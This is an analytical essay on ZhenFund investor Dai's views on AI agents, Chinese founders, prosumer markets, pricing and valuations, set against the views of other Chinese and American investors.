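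Kelly trades only his own money, so he bears the loss from a bad decision. This fits Dai's view that a person still has to bear the loss on an investment, however much of the analysis an agent does. Kelly hasn't disclosed his returns, so the savings don't show that the agents invest well. If the agents run on similar models and data, they may also miss the same things, even when they work separately.

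Dai expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others. In the Google Cloud report, he predicted more "Lee Sedol moments", named after the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, as AI overtakes the best people in more fields. He noted that the average human Go player had improved since then. That is encouraging for human learning but is weak evidence about employment, because people watch professional Go to see humans play, whereas most companies don't care whether a person or a program prepares their accounts.

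By 2026 he was more direct about the people who lose out. He said society would have to deal with unemployment through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or redistributive taxes. Yopedia doesn't record how large the payments should be or whom he would tax. He expected new kinds of work to appear, as they did after the industrial revolution, but thought the change would be faster this time. He advised individuals to outsource execution but not understanding, which is why he sometimes prepares a book without an AI summary.

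### How well his caution holds up

Even in coding, where work is easy to check, Dai's doubts about leaving agents alone have some merit. In the LangChain test that Wallstreetcn reported, the agent failed about a third of the tasks with the better harness. A programmer who hands over thirty such tasks can expect about ten failures, and unless the failures are obvious, someone has to check all thirty.

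These figures support Dai's doubts about leaving agents alone. A researcher who hands over ten such tasks can expect four or five to succeed, and unless the failures are obvious, someone still has to check all ten. It may be reasonable to let an agent watch a training run at 79% if mistakes are easy to correct, but a programmer would usually want to stay involved at 25%.

The timetable he took from Karpathy is harder to judge. Coding agents improved enough between December 2025 and May 2026 to surprise Dai, and if they keep improving at that pace, a decade may be too long an estimate. But self-driving cars also managed short trips early on, and developers then spent years on the rare cases. Coding may also be an easier test than other work, because programmers can check much of the result by running it. A purchase or a market study is harder to check, so agents may need constant supervision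 for longer on those tasks.

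## What does he think Chinese founders should build, and which investors disagree?

Dai advises Chinese founders to make general-purpose tools that individuals anywhere in the world will pay for, and to release each one as soon as a new model makes it possible. ZhenFund has backed several such companies, but also the model maker Moonshot. Other Chinese investors and founders disagree with him about customers, marketing and prices, though some of these disagreements are smaller than they first appear.

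### Model makers or applications

On What's Next, Dai said AI is more like the early chip industry than the mobile internet. Messaging, browsers, online communities and games all existed on PCs before they moved to phones, so mobile start-ups competed mainly over business models, sales channels and ways to grow. In AI, as in the early chip industry, companies spend heavily on research and take turns in the lead, and each generation of the technology makes new products possible. If he is right, a fund can make money from the research, the products or both.

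Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), managing director of GSR Ventures, wanted to invest only in products. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI* reported in 2024 that he had backed no mainland company focused on large language models the year before. "I believe in applications and those that can commercialise immediately," he said. He thought funds that bet on several model developers were afraid of missing out. He called Moonshot's Yang Zhilin an excellent technologist but said Yang hadn't made clear to him how Moonshot would make money.

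That complaint was fair in 2024, and Moonshot took about three years to reach $300 million in annual recurring revenue. But investors who waited for the revenue had to buy in at a valuation in the tens of billions. Alex Zhou, a managing partner at Qiming Venture Partners, says in KrASIA's *Qiming's Alex Zhou on staying half a step ahead* that most institutions missed the model companies two or three years ago and, by the start of 2026, were eager to make up for it. Qiming had invested in Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in December 2021.

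Zhu would still have needed to pick the right company. China had more than 200 large language models by 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, and few of their makers have done as well as Moonshot. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, one of the better-known firms, started as a model company in 2023 and now builds agents for businesses on other companies' open models. So not investing in any model company was a mistake for an investor who could recognise Yang early, but it may have been sensible for others.

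By September 2025 Zhu was much more hopeful, though his hopes were still for applications. Jin Zhigang (金志刚, 2025) reports in *大模型会吃掉所有软件吗* ("Will large models eat all software?") that Zhu told young founders applications would boom in 2026 and the next ByteDance had probably already been founded. In 2024 he had asked whether a product could earn money at once, but now he said he looked only at whether users stayed.

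### Whom to sell to

Dai said on What's Next that Chinese founders who sell software to American companies start well behind, partly because of geopolitics and partly because they don't know the market. He considers individuals easier to serve. People who have to make slides in Brazil or Japan want much the same thing as those in China or America, so a small team can sell to all of them from the first day. Dai calls these customers prosumers, meaning people who pay for a professional tool themselves, without a company purchasing process.

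In Google Cloud's report, he said that many Chinese companies fail abroad because they push an idea from home onto a market they don't understand. He suggested that a company can avoid this by serving a universal need, as Temu does with cheap goods and Douyin with short videos, or by having a founder who knows foreign products very well. Xiao Hong of Manus never studied abroad, but he started using Yahoo, Google and Facebook early, and Dai thinks this gave him international taste.

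While the technology is young, Dai also prefers horizontal products, which serve many kinds of work. According to Yopedia, he thinks a vertical product, made for one industry, can trap its maker when the technology changes. For example, if a start-up spends a year building a contract checker around one model's weaknesses, and the next model doesn't have them, most of that work becomes worthless. A general agent, by contrast, gets better when its maker plugs in the new model.

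Chen Mian, the founder of the design agent Lovart, chose a specialised market for nearly the opposite reason. He said in the Google Cloud report that specialised data is harder to get for a general model, so it may protect a company for longer. He wasn't sure, since a capable enough model might learn without it.

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), who chairs the venture firm Sinovation Ventures, would rather sell to businesses. He told the Financial Times that his company 01.AI works with banks, insurers, mines and energy companies. It charges enough for the initial strategy work to cover its costs and earns more only if the client's results improve. It also wants each client to appoint a chief AI officer who reports directly to the chief executive, because IT departments are usually too cautious. Lee thinks perhaps one company in a hundred is ready for this.

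To earn $100 million a year, a company needs about 208,000 individual subscribers at an illustrative $40 a month, or fifty business customers at $2 million a year each. But if one business in a hundred is ready, the company has to find those fifty customers among 5,000 businesses, and then send people to work with each customer.

According to the summary of a televised conversation in *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Lee, 2026), agents are worth most to businesses, whose private data protects them from competitors. The summary also describes consumer software as offering start-ups in China less than people had expected, and advises them to work on business products, hardware or whatever the giants have overlooked. Lee had told the Financial Times that he expected those giants, among them ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, to lead the world in consumer apps.

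Dai could accept most of this, because his prosumer companies sell mainly outside China and don't have to beat ByteDance at home. Lee also says that Chinese companies don't like paying subscription fees, which is another reason to sell abroad. They do disagree about how much service a customer needs. Both think a company has to reorganise before AI is worth much to it, but Dai would sell to the employee in the meantime.

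Manus's revenue in 2025 showed that individuals will pay for an agent. Businesses then spent far more on AI coding than Dai had foreseen, which supports Lee's argument, although much of that money went to American model companies. Selling to individuals also did not keep Manus out of geopolitics, since the Chinese government undid the company's sale to Meta. Months before that sale, Xiao had written in the Google Cloud report that founders who go abroad must take geopolitical risks as seriously as fundraising and product development.

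Dai sees a second market in cheap entertainment. China has a huge stock of online novels, and many people no longer want to read long texts, so companies use AI to turn the novels into comics and short animated dramas. Dai connected this with *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen's book on how new technologies often enter at the bottom of a market and move up. A company such as Runway that sets out to replace Hollywood starts at the top, where viewers notice flaws, while someone reading a comic on a phone only needs to understand what is happening.

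This is a good account of where imperfect video can sell, but it doesn't fit well with his other advice. Comic dramas take time to watch, and Dai says users have no more time to give.

### How to win users and charge them

Dai said on What's Next that ten years ago people had empty time on their phones that a new app could fill, but now an app has to take every minute from Instagram, TikTok or Douyin. A start-up can buy advertising, but the large companies have more money and more experience of buying it. Dai therefore thinks a start-up should watch the models closely and be the first to turn a new ability into a product so astonishing that people tell each other about it. His examples were ChatGPT, Midjourney, Cursor and Manus.

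Chen agrees. He said most advertising spending is useless for AI products, and that Manus and Genspark became popular because people could see an AI operate a browser or make slides. Dai is looking for productivity tools, so Zhu's search for the next ByteDance would not appeal to him.

Hu Zheren, a serial founder and former investor, made the best objection in the Google Cloud report. He thinks of a product as content whose form others can quickly copy, so he argues that a company becomes really large only if it has the channels and money to reach enough people. Crystal Huang of the American venture firm GV had seen AI companies reach tens of millions of dollars in yearly revenue and then fade from attention, sometimes because a slightly better rival appeared a week later.

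Being first attracts users but doesn't keep them. Zhu told the same audience in September 2025 that winning back a lost user may cost an AI product more than ten times what it costs a mobile one. A company that loses 10% of its subscribers every month has only 28% of the original ones left after a year. Its total can still grow by 20% a month if it adds new subscribers equal to 30% of the previous month's total, so it can look very successful from outside until it runs out of curious people to sign up. Manus's revenue growth of 20% a month therefore doesn't rule out heavy subscriber losses.

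Dai was less certain about pricing. He said on What's Next that Manus charged a fixed fee plus more for heavy use, and that most of its revenue came from usage charges. People at the company and its investors kept arguing about whether this was right. Charging for use protects the profit margin, because customers who cost more pay more, but it makes people hesitate before they give the agent a job. With a flat fee, they use it without thinking about the cost. Dai said it was hard to test the two pricing models on different groups of customers, and that he didn't know which would be best in two or three years.

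Suppose a company has 100 subscribers who each pay a flat $40 a month, and computing costs it $5 a month for each light user and $100 for each heavy one. With ten heavy users, the company takes in $4,000 and spends $1,450. With forty, it spends $4,300 and loses money. A general chatbot has plenty of light users to make up for the heavy ones, but an agent for professionals attracts heavy users who will leave it working all night.

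In the Google Cloud report, Apoorv Agrawal of the American investment firm Altimeter Capital advised start-ups to match the price to the value the customer receives. Lee tries to do this by charging for results, but that is hard when the customer is an individual who wants a slide deck. Charging for use is also risky because revenue falls as soon as customers economise, and by May 2026 Dai had seen many companies cut their token use.

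### Where the value settles

Dai compares the harness around a model to an operating system, and the model to a processor that the harness's maker can replace. Li Guangmi, who founded the Chinese investment firm Shixiang, thinks models are becoming the operating system. If Li is right, abilities that a company like Manus now adds, such as planning, memory and tool use, will gradually move into the model, and customers will have less reason to pay anyone but the model's maker.

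Some people who build applications share that fear. Chen said that stronger models may destroy any barrier a company thinks it has. Hu asked why anyone would need today's general agents if AI could write a slide-making agent on request and save it for next time. He added that products still have to work in real situations, which is harder than generating the code.

Sarah Guo and Mike Vernal of the American venture firm Conviction, also in the Google Cloud report, test this by asking whether a founder feels pleased or worried when a new model comes out. On Dai's theory, Manus should be pleased, because it can adopt the new model, and when several suppliers offer good ones, none of them can dictate terms to it. Xiao went further and said that once open models match closed ones, an application company can keep the profit it used to pay to the model maker.

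If models become cheap and interchangeable, Manus and Genspark keep more of their revenue, but Moonshot, a model maker ZhenFund also backs, has less power over its prices. If Li is right, Moonshot could gain what the application companies lose. Holding both kinds of company protects the fund somewhat, whatever Dai believes about harnesses. HongShan has also invested in both. Its partner Zheng Qingsheng lists Moonshot, MiniMax, Manus and Opus Clip among the investments he has led.

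Anthropic and OpenAI take most of the revenue of AI start-ups, which seems to support Li's view. But both also sell their own harnesses, and customers pay for the model and harness together, so the revenue doesn't show which one they value. It would be better evidence if a large independent agent company switched its main model and kept its customers and profit margin.

### How much revenue justifies a price

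Zhou told the outlet IPO Zaozhidao, in the interview that KrASIA translated, that public investors will eventually value any company at a multiple of its revenue. He said the multiple may be 5 to 15 for ordinary business software and 20 to 100 for a fashionable field whose technology is still advancing fast. Scarcity and excitement can add a premium, but it won't last if revenue doesn't grow.

Meta paid about $2 billion for Manus, which had $100 million in annual recurring revenue. That is a multiple of about 20, at the bottom of Zhou's higher range. Moonshot's multiple, based on its June revenue, was above 160. At the same $50 billion valuation, Moonshot would need $500 million a year in revenue for a multiple of 100, and $2.5 billion for a multiple of 20. Its revenue has probably grown since June, but it still needs to grow much more.

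Guo Shanshan (郭山汕), a former Sequoia China partner who now invests mainly in public markets, used a multiple of 20 times annual recurring revenue in the Google Cloud report. At that multiple, a company needs only $500 million in recurring revenue to be worth $10 billion. Guo thought the hard part was keeping that revenue and eventually making about the same amount in profit.

Dai and Zhou both care about revenue, but Zhou is calmer about the overall market. He points out that China's token use grew 1,800-fold in two years, much faster than its computing capacity. This probably wouldn't reassure Dai, who doesn't expect payments to grow as fast as token use and thinks there can be a bubble even when chips are in heavy use. Zhou still describes this year's market as the most speculative he has seen in 15 years. Investors he had never heard of were offering more money to companies that had just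 raised some, at valuations 50–100% higher.

They differ more over when to invest. Zhou tries to invest after a technology has been shown to work but before it has customers. For large language models, he dates that proof to GPT-3, in June 2020. He says a fund that invests earlier may wait ten or fifteen years for its money even if it picks the winner, so the work is better left to national laboratories. The new labs that Dai speaks well of are at this earlier stage, still looking for a method nobody has found.

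Zhou makes exceptions too. He said the latest valuation of Kling AI, a video-generation company, was very high and the investment was not a normal venture deal, but he was willing to invest because his team understood the field. ZhenFund aims to be the largest investor in a company's first round, according to Yopedia. Companies at that stage usually have no revenue to multiply, so the rule matters to ZhenFund mostly late in an investment.

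### Did the thesis or the people come first?

ZhenFund has to judge founders because there is no revenue to examine. According to Yopedia, Dai looks for learning ability, leadership, creativity and willpower. He also wants people who adopt new technology early, understand it deeply and reach their own conclusions about it. He sorts founders into types, listed in the machine summary as the small genius, the old driver, the scientist and the supermodel. "Old driver" is Chinese slang for an experienced hand. "Supermodel" may be a mistranslation of 超模, which gamers use for a character who is too powerful for the game.

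Zhou complains that many investors now have an almost superstitious faith in young founders, partly because DeepSeek's core team included doctoral students. Dai likes young founders, but he said in the Google Cloud report that the market won't be lenient with them because of their age. He said a successful young founder has to be a mature businessperson who can do the work personally and draw on other people's experience and resources.

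The order of events mostly suggests that Dai drew his theory from ZhenFund's portfolio rather than building the portfolio around the theory. He set out his case for worldwide prosumer tools in 2025, when HeyGen, Manus and Genspark were already selling. On What's Next, he said he had noticed that the portfolio companies that had done well abroad were nearly all horizontal and aimed at prosumers. This observation is useful, but it leaves out any similar companies that failed.

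The same explanation fits Moonshot. At the end of 2024, when ZhenFund was already an investor, Dai doubted that Chinese model companies could catch up. A fund that had invested because of a theory about Chinese models would have had reason to regret it by then, but a fund that had invested because of Yang Zhilin could wait.

Agents are a closer case. ZhenFund held its salon on agents in March 2024, a year before Manus came out, and Dai said on What's Next that the boom in agents hadn't surprised him much because he and his colleagues had expected it early. But Xiao's company dates from 2022. It first sold Monica, an AI extension for web browsers, and then spent six months building a browser that Xiao decided not to release. If Yuan Liu's first investment came during those years, it was a bet on Xiao, because the company had no agent yet.

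Dai's description of ZhenFund's method supports this. He says the firm tries to find excellent people before their field becomes fashionable. It followed two young Tsinghua researchers for years because of their academic work. They later started companies in robot brains and world models, fields that have little to do with office tools for prosumers.

His broader beliefs probably did influence ZhenFund's investments. The firm went "all in" on AI in early 2023, which determined where its partners looked for people. His narrower advice may also have begun to guide some later deals. In December 2025, Dai classed a recent investment in a video-generation company, which the transcript calls "Polo", as another horizontal prosumer business.
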